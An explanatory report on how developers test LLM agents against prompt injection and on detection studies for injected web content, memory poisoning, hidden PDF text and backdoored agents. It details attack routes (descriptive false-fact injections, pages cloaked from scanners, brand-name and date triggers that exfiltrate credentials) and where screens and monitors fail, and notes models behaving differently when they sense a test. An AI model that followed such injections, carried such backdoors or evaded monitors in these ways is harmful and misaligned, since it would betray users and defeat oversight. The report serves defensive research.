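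OpenAI has also moved away from fixed tests. For GPT-5.2, it measured resistance to known attacks in tool output. For GPT-6 Astra, it dropped those tests because recent models pass nearly all of them, and used an automated attacker called GPT-Red instead. But OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models to resist attacks. In its jailbreak tests, half of the fixed prompts came from an attacker that had not contributed to the training data. The GPT-6 Astra card does not mention the same precaution for prompt injection, so those results may partly reflect training against the same attacker.

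The design of the test environment also affects the results. OpenAI tested its agents on a simulated message board that contained instructions to do things such as disclose private information, and repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time, compared with 3.77% in OpenAI's ordinary tests of indirect injection. GPT-6 Astra never followed them, though it engaged with the board in 27% of runs.

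### How the same cards test malicious users

Anthropic mostly tests for malicious use by asking the model to do something harmful and counting how often it refuses. One test gives a coding agent 61 requests that break the company's rules, such as requests to write malware, and runs each ten times. Another 61 requests look sensitive but are allowed, such as testing a website for weaknesses. These show whether a model has a high refusal rate only because it refuses too much.

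| Model | Refused malicious coding requests | Completed allowed coding requests | Refused malicious computer-use tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 93.75% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 85.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 84.68% |

The figures come from the September card, and Anthropic ran the tests without the additional safeguards it uses in its products. The computer-use test has 112 tasks, including unauthorised surveillance and the production of harmful content. Opus 5 was the best of the three at refusing these tasks but the worst at refusing malicious coding requests, so a single refusal rate would poorly summarise how a model treats malicious users. In the July card, Opus 5 refused 89.00% of the coding requests. Anthropic attributes such changes between cards to updates in its tests.

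These two tests can't show whether malicious users succeed more often than injections, because their tasks, attackers and definitions of failure differ. In the refusal test, the user openly asks for something harmful. In the injection test, the user's task is legitimate, and the attack is a text optimised to make the agent do something else. Subtracting the refusal test's 83.6% from 100% gives 16.4%, which is higher than the 2.68% of attempts that succeeded with Shade's older version, but the same comparison with the stronger version would suggest the opposite.

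OpenAI comes closer to comparing direct and indirect injection within one card, because it uses GPT-Red to test both. Against GPT-6 Astra, direct attacks succeeded about 0.01% of the time and indirect attacks about 0.21%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives success rates against GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones.

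For both models, attacks through the environment worked much more often than attacks through the user's message, as they did in the first public competition. The difference cannot be attributed to the route alone, because OpenAI does not indicate that the attacks pursued the same goals in the same applications. Scores on the direct test are also so close to the maximum that they barely distinguish one model from another.

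OpenAI uses different measures for jailbreaks and indirect injection. When it tests a model against jailbreak attackers who adapt over several messages, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. For indirect injection, OpenAI reports the average share of individual attacks that fail. The two results cannot be compared directly, because only the jailbreak test becomes harder to pass as the number of attempts grows.

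### What an interested party's tests can show

Unlike outsiders, a developer can turn safeguards on and off, see when a request goes to another model, and run thousands of attempts without having its account banned. For example, comparing Opus 5 with and without probes helps show the effect of the probes, because the scenarios and attacker stay the same.

But the developer also chooses which tests to publish. In an early 2026 headline, VentureBeat described prompt injection as a metric for which one developer (Anthropic) publishes numbers. OpenAI has since published rates for direct and indirect attacks, though in less detail. Its main figures do not separate browsers from coding or tools, or show the same model with and without safeguards. Figures for other companies often come from their competitors. For example, Anthropic's September card gives an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15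 attempts for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another developer in that comparison.

GPT-6 Astra came out two days later and had a rate of 8.5% on a nearly identical version of the benchmark. This is about eight times Fable 5.1's 1.0%, even though OpenAI had its safeguards on and Anthropic had left out those specific to prompt injection. Gray Swan's involvement makes the difference more credible than if each company had used its own test.

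OpenAI's results also show why outside tests are useful. If 15 attempts were independent and each had the 0.21% success rate from OpenAI's internal test, at least one would succeed about 3.1% of the time. Gray Swan's attacks reached 8.5%. The tasks differ, so the internal figure may still be correct, but a reader who saw only that figure would probably overestimate the model's robustness.

Outside testers also make mistakes. Gray Swan found that some tests in Anthropic's earlier system cards had run with thinking switched on, although the cards labelled them "without thinking". Anthropic corrected the results in September. It also published the 90.93% attack success rate against its own model and plans to use the stronger attacker as its main coding test. Both are some evidence that Anthropic does not simply choose flattering results.

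A harder problem is that models may recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2's general behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5, analysis of the model's internal states suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The audit did not measure prompt injection specifically, but if a model is more suspicious of web pages that look like part of a test, attacks through ordinary pages could succeed more often than the published rates suggest.

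## Detection studies: screening user messages and web content

Several safeguards in the developers' tests are text screens, programs that check a message or page for signs of an attack before the agent acts on it. A deployer can add a screen without retraining the agent's model. A useful screen needs a low false alarm rate as well as a low miss rate, because a screen that flagged everything would never miss an attack.

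### How a text screen works

When the shopping agent opens a product page, the deployer's software passes the text to the screen before the agent reads it. Most small screens can process only a limited amount of text at once. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen released screens with limits of 512 to 2,048 tokens. For Meta's Prompt Guard, the software splits longer text into segments of 512 tokens, scores each one and keeps the highest score. With most of the others, Liu cut off any text over the limit, so an injection near the end of a long page would never reach the screen.

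The score ranges from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the text looks more like an attack. If the score exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5, the screen flags the text. The deployer's software then either removes the text or stops the task and asks a person what to do. After a false alarm, either response can prevent the user's task from being completed. In one of Liu's tests, a user asked an agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returned a sentence confirming that the password had changed, and a screen called PIGuard scored this harmless sentence 1.00.

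Raising a screen's threshold for flagging text reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. To compare screens fairly, researchers can set each one's threshold to give the same false alarm rate, such as 1%, and then count the attacks each one misses.

### Judging a user's message

A user's message is usually short and comes from an account that the deployer can identify. It is also supposed to contain instructions, so finding one is not evidence of an attack. The screen has to classify messages by whether the user wants something the deployer forbids. For example, a customer who asks for a discount may be entitled to one, but a single message often does not contain enough information to tell.

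An earlier version of Anthropic's screen for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons checked the user's message and the model's reply separately, and attackers found exchanges in which each half looked harmless by itself. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced it with a screen that reads the reply in the context of the message, while the model is still writing. To save computation, a lightweight first stage checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate second stage. A false alarm in the first stage therefore uses some extra computation but does not block the user. In one version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage.

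The final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. Some of the flagged traffic may have been genuine attacks, so the false alarm rate was at most about 0.05%.

Cunningham and colleagues measured misses by counting how often paid testers found an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found 13 such attacks in about 695,000 attempts against the older design and 2 in about 226,000 against the first version that read messages and replies together. The rate per attempt roughly halved, but with so few successes the difference could easily be due to chance. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system and found no attack that got it to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model.

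This is strong evidence, but only for one narrow subject that rarely comes up in ordinary conversation. Screening messages to a shop's agent is harder because honest customers routinely ask about prices and refunds, often in the same words as dishonest ones.

Screens that rely on particular words can block honest users. The NotInject test consists of harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that one screen, Granite, flagged 2 of 113 prompts with one such word and 12 of 113 with three. Two other screens flagged none, although a screen that rarely flags anything would get the same result. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) adds that NotInject may underestimate the problem, because its prompts are built around a set of suspicious words, while real requests are more varied.

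### Judging a web page

Web content should rarely contain instructions for the agent, so a command addressed to an AI system is a much stronger warning sign there than in a user's message. But web pages are long, combine text from many authors and contain plenty of harmless commands, such as to heat the oven in a recipe or to run a program in an installation guide. Some pages quote injections to explain them. When Google searched an archive of the public web for typical attack phrases, most of the matches were harmless, including research papers and security articles. Google then used its Gemini model to judge whether each suspicious passage fitted the rest of the page, and people checked the results, but an agent in the middle of a task can seldom wait for a person to check every page.

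Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, tested screens on 9,175 pairs of web pages. The two pages in a pair are the same except that one contains an injection, so a screen cannot do well just by learning which topics or layouts are common among attacked pages. The paper gives each screen's accuracy and false alarm rate. Because half of the pages contain an attack, the miss rate follows from these:

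$$\text{miss rate}=2\,(1-\text{accuracy})-\text{false alarm rate}$$

For GPT-6 Astra reading the pages as HTML, this gives $2(1-0.911)-0.143=0.035$, or 3.5%. The figures in the table are slightly approximate because the researchers left out pages on which a model refused to answer.

| Screen, reading HTML | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.5% | 14.3% |
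| GPT-5.5 | 2.4% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.1% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19.9% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.1% | 1.4% |

Claude Sonnet 5 missed almost no attacks, but it flagged a quarter of the clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 raised far fewer false alarms but missed a fifth of the attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard, a small model that Chen and colleagues trained for this task, did well on both measures and cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the large general models. It was trained on other pages from the same collection, so it may do worse on pages from other sources.

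The test probably understates every screen's miss rate because it leaves out injections that existing tools do not recognise. Most of the injections come from real websites, and a page entered the collection only if a classifier or a keyword search had flagged it. Three language models then judged each page twice, and the researchers kept the pages with at least four positive verdicts out of six.

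Chen and colleagues also gave the models ordinary tasks on the attacked pages. In 74% of cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that injection when asked to look for one. This is a reason to run a separate screen that can withhold the page, even if the agent's own model is good at recognising attacks.

### Why a good score may not carry over to another agent

Agents also read tool results, such as calendar entries and payment records, which look quite different from web pages. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from the agent benchmarks AgentDojo, which covers tasks such as email and banking, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The replay used no language model and produced results that were certain to be harmless. Liu then inserted published attacks into these results, and also tested the screens on BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables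 and code.

The table shows false alarms at each screen's usual threshold. To measure misses, Liu set the threshold separately on each benchmark to give a 1% false alarm rate.

| Screen | AgentDojo results falsely flagged | AgentDojo tasks with a false alarm | Misses, AgentDojo | Misses, τ-bench | Misses, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.8% | 0.0% | 62.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 30.6% | 42.1% | 89.6% |
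| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 27.8% | 84.8% | 96.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 97.9% | 47.3% | 4.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 99.5% | 89.9% | 99.3% |

PIGuard had the best BIPIA score of the screens tested but missed nearly every attack on AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 texts from BIPIA, though not the attacks used in this test.

PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard detected 52% of the attacks whose instructions were in its training data and 56% of the others, so training on the wording did not help it detect the same text inside a tool result. A screen that works on user messages may therefore fail on web content even when the attack text is identical.

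False alarm rates carried over better between benchmarks. Screens that often flagged harmless results on AgentDojo tended to do so on τ-bench too, with a rank correlation of 0.67. False alarm rates on ordinary prose were a poor guide to these rates. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of educational web pages but 67% of the harmless τ-bench results. Deployers can easily measure the false alarm rate by running a screen on harmless results from their own agent.

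These tests used fixed attack texts, and an attacker who adapts to a particular screen would raise its miss rate.

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, tested a defence that filters both users' prompts and retrieved content. A second layer then allows each tool call, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. With GPT-5.3-Codex as the agent's model, the defence stopped every attack in the benchmark that would otherwise have succeeded, and it interrupted 1.00% of 899 harmless tool calls. All the attacks came through the environment, so the test did not show how often the defence misses attacks by malicious users. Zhao and colleagues also tailored the defence to their own benchmark and warn against reading the result as a general safety claim.

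### How false alarms add up over a task

Even a 1% false alarm rate per page can produce false alarms in most harmless tasks, because an agent may read many pages during one task. If each task involves 100 harmless pages and the screen flags each page independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm per task is $1-0.99^{100}\approx0.63$, or about 63%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the screen could flag only about one harmless page in 10,000.

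False flags also add up within a page when a screen scores it in segments. In an example from *WAInjectBench* (2025), one screen falsely flagged 2.48% of segments. With an average of 6.7 segments per page, about 15.5% of harmless pages would contain at least one flagged segment.

User messages are less affected because there are fewer of them. If Anthropic's rate of 0.05% applied independently to each exchange, a 20-exchange conversation would have about a 1% chance of being interrupted.

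False alarms are not independent in practice, since a page layout that triggers one will probably trigger another. On AgentDojo, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless results, and tasks had about 3.5 results on average. If false alarms were independent, about 71% of tasks would have at least one, but Liu measured 60%. Differences in task length may also explain part of the gap. When false alarms cluster, fewer tasks fail overall, but if a user depends on a website that the screen handles badly, the agent may fail there every time.

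### Commands, descriptions and product names

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, studied emails and calendar invitations that cause an assistant to store a false note and act on it later. They wrote each attack in a directive form, which tells the assistant what to do, and a descriptive form, which states a false fact or makes a polite request and so does not look like a command. For instance, a descriptive message might claim that a colleague has a new email address, causing the assistant to send confidential documents there later.

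Torres and colleagues ran these texts through two screens. DataFilter, a model trained to deal with prompt injections, caught none of them, directive or descriptive. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, prompted to look for injections, caught 85% of the directive texts but only 6% of the descriptive ones. It tended to treat authoritative language as the sign of an attack. The descriptive texts still worked against undefended assistants, which stored about 98% of the false notes and had an average activation rate of about 60%.

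The paper gives no false alarm rates for the two screens, so even the 85% is weak evidence of how useful GPT-5.4-mini would be in practice. The descriptive texts are also hard to catch in principle, because colleagues do change their addresses and a true announcement can be worded exactly like a false one.

For this reason, Torres and colleagues proposed a check that also considers where the information came from and what harm it could do if stored. The strictest version reduced the share of false notes stored to an average of 15% across three of the four models tested. With the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, 77% were still stored. The attacks were not designed to defeat this check.

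A backdoor trigger can be even harder to detect, because it may contain neither a command nor a false statement. In the earlier Adidas example, the search results are the same whether the agent is clean or poisoned, so a screen that checks only those results has no basis for scoring the page differently. A deployer who already knew the trigger could stop the attack by flagging every page that mentions Adidas, but this would also block every legitimate purchase of the brand.

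The same applies on the user's side when an innocent customer types "sneakers". Chu generalizes this in a theorem that a control at one layer of an agent has no power to detect an attack confined to another. The separation is less strict in practice, since a screen might flag a trigger such as a strange phrase or an invisible button. When the trigger is an ordinary word, the defender has to inspect the model's weights or the agent's actions instead.

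### What a person sees and what software reads

An agent may read a page's underlying text, which can differ from what a person sees displayed. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, tested this with two PDF versions of an algebra quiz. Both looked the same, with five questions and an optional challenge, but the second had extra text in the layer that software extracts, including a sixth problem and several instructions addressed to an AI system.

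Howard asked Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex to prepare a complete answer sheet for each version. Both solved only the visible problems in the first version, but in the second they also solved the hidden sixth problem. Neither visibly complied with the hidden requests to identify itself or provide a signature. Claude's answer sheet stated that the sixth problem was missing from the printed page, and Codex's described the embedded notes as content rather than instructions.

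The experiment consists of only four answer sheets, so it cannot show how often this happens. But it shows why hidden text can get past a defence against commands. The sixth problem was harmless and looked like the other questions, and the user had asked for a complete set of answers, so a screen for hostile instructions would probably not have flagged it. Only comparing it with the displayed page would have revealed that the problem did not belong there.

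*PhantomLint* (2025) describes a tool that looks for hidden prompts in documents, using optical character recognition to read the page as displayed. Its developers ran it on 3,257 papers accepted for a machine-learning conference. It flagged three, all false alarms, a rate of about 0.09%. The test does not reliably measure how often the tool misses hidden prompts. The conference organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, so either the papers' authors had removed them before publication or the tool failed to find them.

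Web pages legitimately contain a lot of text that nobody sees, such as image descriptions for blind users, so flagging every difference between the code and the display would cause many false alarms. To decide whether people could see an injection, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) first separated out page headers, comments and metadata, which browsers do not display. For the rest, the study loaded each page in a browser, waited 30 seconds for the page to finish changing, and checked whether the text was visible.

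Page format also affects a screen's results. Chen and colleagues gave screens the same pages as HTML, as simplified text, as an accessibility tree (the structured description that assistive software uses) and as a screenshot. GPT-5.4 nano missed about 5% of attacks in HTML, with a false alarm rate of 48%. On screenshots, it missed about 75%, with a false alarm rate of 7%. GPT-OSS 20B caught at most 74% of attacks in any single text format. It caught 88% when a flag in any of the three text formats counted, but this rule would also include the false alarms from all three.

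Chen and colleagues kept only pages on which the injection appeared in all four formats. This makes the comparison fair, but real injections may be missing from one of the formats. If an agent works from HTML and its detector checks a screenshot, the detector could miss an injection that appears only in the code.

### When the scanner and the agent receive different pages

Some companies scan websites in advance so that agents can avoid those known to be dangerous. This assumes that the scanner and the agent receive the same page. *A Whole New World* (2025) warns that a website can show a harmless page to a visitor it recognises as a scanner and a malicious one to an agent, so even an accurate scanner would miss the attack.

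Differences also arise without any attacker, because many websites treat automated visitors differently from people. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026), a study of automated browsing on 2,000 websites, cites earlier research that compared an automated scan with the browsing of 30 people. The scan covered the same pages but missed 45% of the websites where those people encountered fingerprinting, which recognises a browser by its characteristics. That research concerned tracking, so the figure does not estimate how many injections a scanner would miss.

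A deployer can avoid much of this problem by screening the copy the agent received, in the same format, just before the agent reads it. The screen then has to run on every page during the task, so its speed and false alarm rate matter more than in an occasional scan.

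## Detection studies: finding a trigger in the model or in the agent's actions

An ordinary word used as a trigger is hard to catch by screening text, so some researchers look for the backdoor in the model or in the agent's actions. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) found that there are still few defences designed for backdoors in agents, and that most of the defences in use come from work on simpler language models.

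### Why ordinary tests miss a dormant backdoor

Suppose that a share $r$ of the test tasks contains the trigger and that the agent then misbehaves with probability $s$. The chance that $n$ independent tests all look normal is

$$(1-rs)^n$$

If one task in 10,000 contains the trigger and the backdoor always works, 1,000 tests have about a 90% chance of finding nothing.

When the trigger is in the user's message, $r$ depends only on what the testers type. When the trigger is in the environment, $r$ also depends on whether the agent opens the right page while the trigger is on it. If the trigger is a brand that the test shop does not stock, $r$ is zero no matter how many requests the testers try.

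Testers can fail to activate a backdoor even when they know its trigger. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, planted backdoors in agents that work from screenshots. In their first test of one model, the trigger never worked because they had not resized the screenshots as they had during training. When they repeated the test at the right size, the trigger worked in 989 of 1,000 steps.

Standard benchmarks are no better at exposing a backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues ran 18 of them on their poisoned models, which sent out the user's credentials once the system date reached a certain year. On average, the larger poisoned models scored between 0.1 points below and 0.6 points above the original model. The smaller ones scored about 6 points below it, but a harmless model trained on the clean half of the same data scored similarly. The four benchmarks that measure truthfulness, bias and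 appropriate refusal did not separate poisoned from harmless models either, and the poisoned models did better on the refusal benchmark. Benchmarks measure average behaviour on ordinary inputs, where the poisoned models behave normally.

### One detector tested on both trigger positions

Yang and colleagues ran the only direct comparison of how detectable a trigger is in the user's message and in the environment. They applied DAN, an existing method for finding backdoors in text classifiers, to both of their poisoned shopping agents.

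DAN examines the model's hidden states, the numbers that the model computes on the way to choosing its next token. The defender first records these states on clean runs, then measures how far a new state $h$ lies from them:

$$d(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average clean state and $\Sigma$ describes how clean states vary. This measure, the Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean states vary little. Yang and colleagues calculated it for the agent's thoughts, using either the state at the last token or the average state over all tokens.

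They report two measures, AUROC and miss rate. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned run higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%. The miss rate in the table applies when the detector's threshold flags 5% of clean validation runs.

| Setting | AUROC, trigger in the request | Misses, trigger in the request | AUROC, trigger in the search results | Misses, trigger in the search results |
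|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step unknown, last token | 74% | 95% | 62% | 100% |
| Step unknown, average | 74% | 96% | 65% | 100% |
| Step known, last token | 81% | 83% | 68% | 100% |
| Step known, average | 82% | 91% | 69% | 100% |

A detector that flagged 5% of runs at random would miss 95% of attacks, so DAN did no better than guessing at this threshold when the step was unknown. Its AUROC could still be 74% because AUROC covers every possible threshold, including those with false alarm rates that no deployer would accept. The poisoned runs looked somewhat more unusual than typical clean runs, but hardly ever more unusual than the strangest 5% of them.

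In the "step known" rows, the researchers told the detector when the trigger appeared, so it had to check only the next thought. Yang and colleagues call this impractical. It is more practical for their request trigger, which changed the agent's first search, because a defender could check the first thought of every task. For the trigger in the search results, the defender would have to know which page contained it, and even then the detector missed every attack.

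Yang and colleagues blame the poor results on the length of the agent's thoughts, in which the planted response is only a short phrase. This applies to both agents, so it does not explain why the search-results trigger was harder to detect. One possible reason is that a clean agent also sometimes picks an Adidas shoe from a page of results. The backdoor also worked in only 78% of tests, and the paper does not make clear whether the other runs counted as misses. If so, they could explain some of the misses but not a 100% miss rate. The comparison covers one detector, one task and a model from 2023, so the gap may differ for other agents.

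Some detectors for ordinary chat models compare the probabilities that a suspect model and a reference model assign to each output token, since a poisoned model may give its planted response an unusually high probability. Feng and colleagues tried this signal in agents. The tokens that the attacker wanted received slightly higher probabilities on average, but the difference varied between tasks, and the AUROC over all tasks and attacks was only modestly above 50%.

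Feng and colleagues suggest that the signal is weak because the malicious effect can come several steps after the trigger and mix with ordinary reasoning, retrieved documents and tool results. Another possible explanation is that their attacks left the model's parameters unchanged, so comparing it with a reference model could reveal little. For the same reason, the result provides little evidence about backdoors in a model's weights.

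### Comparing actions with thoughts and requests

*Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents ReAgent, a method that looks for contradictions in the agent's behaviour. At every step, ReAgent checks whether the action fits the thought before it. An agent fails this check if it writes that it needs to find a file and then deletes the whole directory. Once the task is complete, the model reconstructs the user's request from the agent's thoughts alone, and ReAgent compares the reconstruction with the real request. The first check suits backdoors that change only the actions. If the poisoning also changes the thoughts to fit the actions, the second check should find that the thoughts no longer match the request.

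The agent's own model carries out both checks. The defender does not need access to the weights, but must see the agent's thoughts and write a few worked examples for each type of task. The method also assumes that the poisoned model can still analyse its own behaviour properly.

Li and colleagues tested three models with both kinds of backdoor. The trigger was always an ordinary word or file type in the user's request.

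| Task | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 24–47% | 3–6% |
| Database | 2–33% | 5–10% |
| Online shop | 10–48% | 12–24% |

These results are much better than those of the other defences in the same tests. For example, attacks still succeeded 46% to 99% of the time when the user's request was reworded before the agent read it, because a reworded request for sneakers still asks for sneakers. Removing words that make a sentence less fluent would not have helped either, because this method ranked the trigger only about twentieth on average among the suspicious words. It ranked a nonsense trigger from earlier research first.

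ReAgent had its highest false alarm rates in the shop. In one case, the user asked for something below $40, the reconstruction said "within my price range", and the model treated this as a contradiction. Li and colleagues also say their method is weak against biased shopping, since buying Adidas sneakers is consistent with a request for sneakers.

The miss rates overstate the protection because the second check runs only after the agent has finished. It can reveal that the agent deleted rows from a database but cannot prevent the deletion. In the database task, this check alone reduced misses to as little as 4% for backdoors that changed both thoughts and actions. To benefit fully, a deployer would need a way to undo the agent's actions.

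ReAgent may work better with a better model. With GPT-4o, it missed 12% of attacks in the operating-system task, compared with 24% and 44% for the two kinds of backdoor with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The method doesn't depend on where the trigger is, so it might also work for triggers in web pages. But an agent often has good reasons to change its plan after reading a page, which could cause more false alarms.

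### Checking each tool call before it runs

Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that inspects an agent's tool calls rather than its replies, because their poisoned agents' replies concealed the malicious call. A small classifier first rates each call as safe, suspicious or critical. Critical calls go to a language model that checks the conversation to determine whether the user's request justifies the call.

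| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | False alarms | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| Classifier, then Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| Classifier, then GPT-5 nano | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| Classifier, then Qwen3.5-0.8B | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

Every malicious call in the test was the same upload command, placed in different conversations. The 100% detection rate therefore shows that the monitor consistently recognised one harmful command, which the classifier had not seen in training. It doesn't show how many other harmful commands the monitor would catch. The false alarm rates are more informative because the harmless calls included thousands of different commands.

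The delays would probably be shorter in ordinary use. In the test, about 43% of calls went to the second model, and the published rates imply that roughly a third of calls were malicious. If nearly all calls were harmless, about 16% would go to the second model, and the average delay with Qwen3.5-2B would fall to about 200 milliseconds.

A monitor of this kind needs no access to the model and no knowledge of the trigger, so a deployer can use it with any agent whose calls it can intercept. It should work equally well whether the trigger was in the request, on a web page or in the system prompt, as long as the resulting call looks dangerous. It would probably miss a trigger that makes the agent order Adidas sneakers for a customer who asked for sneakers, because the order looks harmless and fits the request.

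### Examining the model before anyone uses it

Pallakonda and colleagues also tested two methods for detecting the backdoor before deployment. The first is to raise the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At high temperature, the model occasionally makes the malicious call without the trigger.

At a temperature of 2.0, the poisoned models made the malicious call on 2.1% to 4.1% of ordinary requests, up from at most 0.6% at the lowest temperature. A model trained the same way except for the poisoned data made none in 12,000 trials.

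The researchers recognised the malicious call because they had planted it. A real defender would not know which call to look for, so they would need a general detector of dangerous calls. The small classifier from the monitor flags about 16% of harmless calls, and these false alarms could easily hide a signal of 2% to 4%. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest combining the two methods but have not tested this on other malicious calls.

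The second method measures how much fine-tuning has changed the model's weights. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the original and fine-tuned weights. Because all fine-tuning changes the weights, the defender also trains a harmless model with the same recipe and compares how much the two models changed.

For the 4-billion-parameter model, the statistic was 0.0067 with poisoning and 0.0030 without. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 0.0410 with poisoning and 0.0280 without. The unpoisoned larger model had changed more than the poisoned smaller one, so no single threshold would work for both. The poisoned models had trained on more data, but the difference between poisoned and unpoisoned models remained when the researchers compared them after the same number of training steps.

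This audit suits organisations that host models and can afford to train one for comparison. It also requires the original model and an accurate training recipe, which a dishonest publisher might not provide. Pallakonda and colleagues did not test how closely the recipes must match.

### Finding triggers on a screen

Kou and colleagues designed IDEA for agents that operate graphical interfaces. Such an agent receives an instruction and a screenshot and decides where to click or what to type. On a normal step, the instruction determines the action, so changing which button it names changes the click. When a trigger on the screen takes effect, the instruction influences the action less, or an unrelated part of the screen influences it more.

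IDEA measures both effects. It replaces the instruction with up to four others, each naming a different item on the screen, and records how far the model's hidden state moves. It then blurs up to four regions of the screen, one at a time, and records the same thing. The final score is

$$\rho=\sqrt{\max(u,0)^2+\max(v,0)^2}$$

Both $u$ and $v$ compare a step with clean steps that are equally unusual. Here $u$ is how much more the state moves when IDEA blurs the most influential region, and $v$ is how much less it moves when the instruction changes. Negative values count as zero, so a strong sign of one effect can raise an alarm even if the other is absent.

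To save time, IDEA first applies a distance measure like the one in DAN and analyzes only the unusual steps further. About 5% of clean steps and at least 98% of triggered ones are kept for this further analysis. Kou and colleagues also tested the distance measure alone. The table gives miss rates for both methods at a 1% false alarm rate, counting only steps on which the backdoor worked.

| Trigger and planted action | Distance alone | IDEA |
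|---|---|---|
| Icon in a fixed place; click on a fixed point | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Icon in a fixed place; type the attacker's text | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Banner; click on the banner | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Icon in a random place; click on the icon | 46.8% | 3.8% |
| Faint pattern over the whole screen | 10.9% | 10.2% |

The distance measure worked far better in Kou and colleagues' study than on Yang and colleagues' shopping agent, although the triggers in both were in the environment. Triggers in the environment are therefore not always hard to detect. The difference may be because Kou and colleagues measured the state immediately before a short action, whereas the shopping agent's planted phrase was part of a long thought. The models and tasks also differed, which could explain some or all of the gap.

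Kou and colleagues chose the form of the score after seeing results for these five backdoors, so they tested it on two new ones. IDEA caught 97.5% of attacks with a new full-screen pattern, slightly fewer than the distance measure's 99.8%. On a larger model with the randomly placed icon, IDEA caught 88.3% and the distance measure only 30.1%.

IDEA adds 9% to 10% to the time of a normal step and shows a person which part of the screen caused the alarm. It requires access to the model's weights and about 400 clean steps for calibration. At a stricter false alarm rate of 0.5%, IDEA missed about 30% of attacks with the randomly placed icon and 43% of those with the full-screen pattern. The method covers only backdoors in the model's weights that are triggered by something on the screen, so it does not cover an unmodified agent that follows a misleading pop-up.

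### Which defender can use which method

| Method | What the defender must have | Position of the trigger in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual hidden states (Yang and colleagues) | Weights and clean runs | Request, search results |
| Token probabilities (Feng and colleagues) | Token probabilities and a reference model | Planning, memory, tool results |
| ReAgent (Li and colleagues) | The request, thoughts and actions | Request |
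| Tool-call monitor (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Tool calls and the conversation | Date in the system prompt |
| High-temperature sampling (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Weights and a way to recognise malicious calls | Date in the system prompt |
| Weight audit (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Weights, the original model and the training recipe | Date in the system prompt |
| IDEA (Kou and colleagues) | Weights and clean screens | Screen |

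A company that rents a model from a developer such as OpenAI cannot inspect the weights, but it can monitor tool calls, and it can use ReAgent if the service shows the agent's thoughts. IDEA is the only method designed for triggers in just one of two places, the request or the environment. The others could in principle work for both, but only Yang and colleagues have tested the same detector on matched triggers in the two places.

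Methods that check every action can also raise more false alarms as a task gets longer. If alarms were independent, the tool-call monitor, with a false-alarm rate of 1.73% per action, would raise at least one in about 58% of harmless 50-action tasks. At IDEA's measured rate of about 0.7%, the figure would be about 30%.

### Controls that do not depend on recognising the attack

A deployer can also limit the damage without knowing whether an attack is under way. Matsuoka analyses which controls would stop a scenario in which many agents carry a dormant rule and destroy data when a common trigger reaches them. The scenario requires all the conditions in this expression:

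$$I\land D\land T\land A\land W\land U\ \land\ \bigl[(R_I\land R_T)\lor(R_S\land R_T)\lor R_P\bigr]$$

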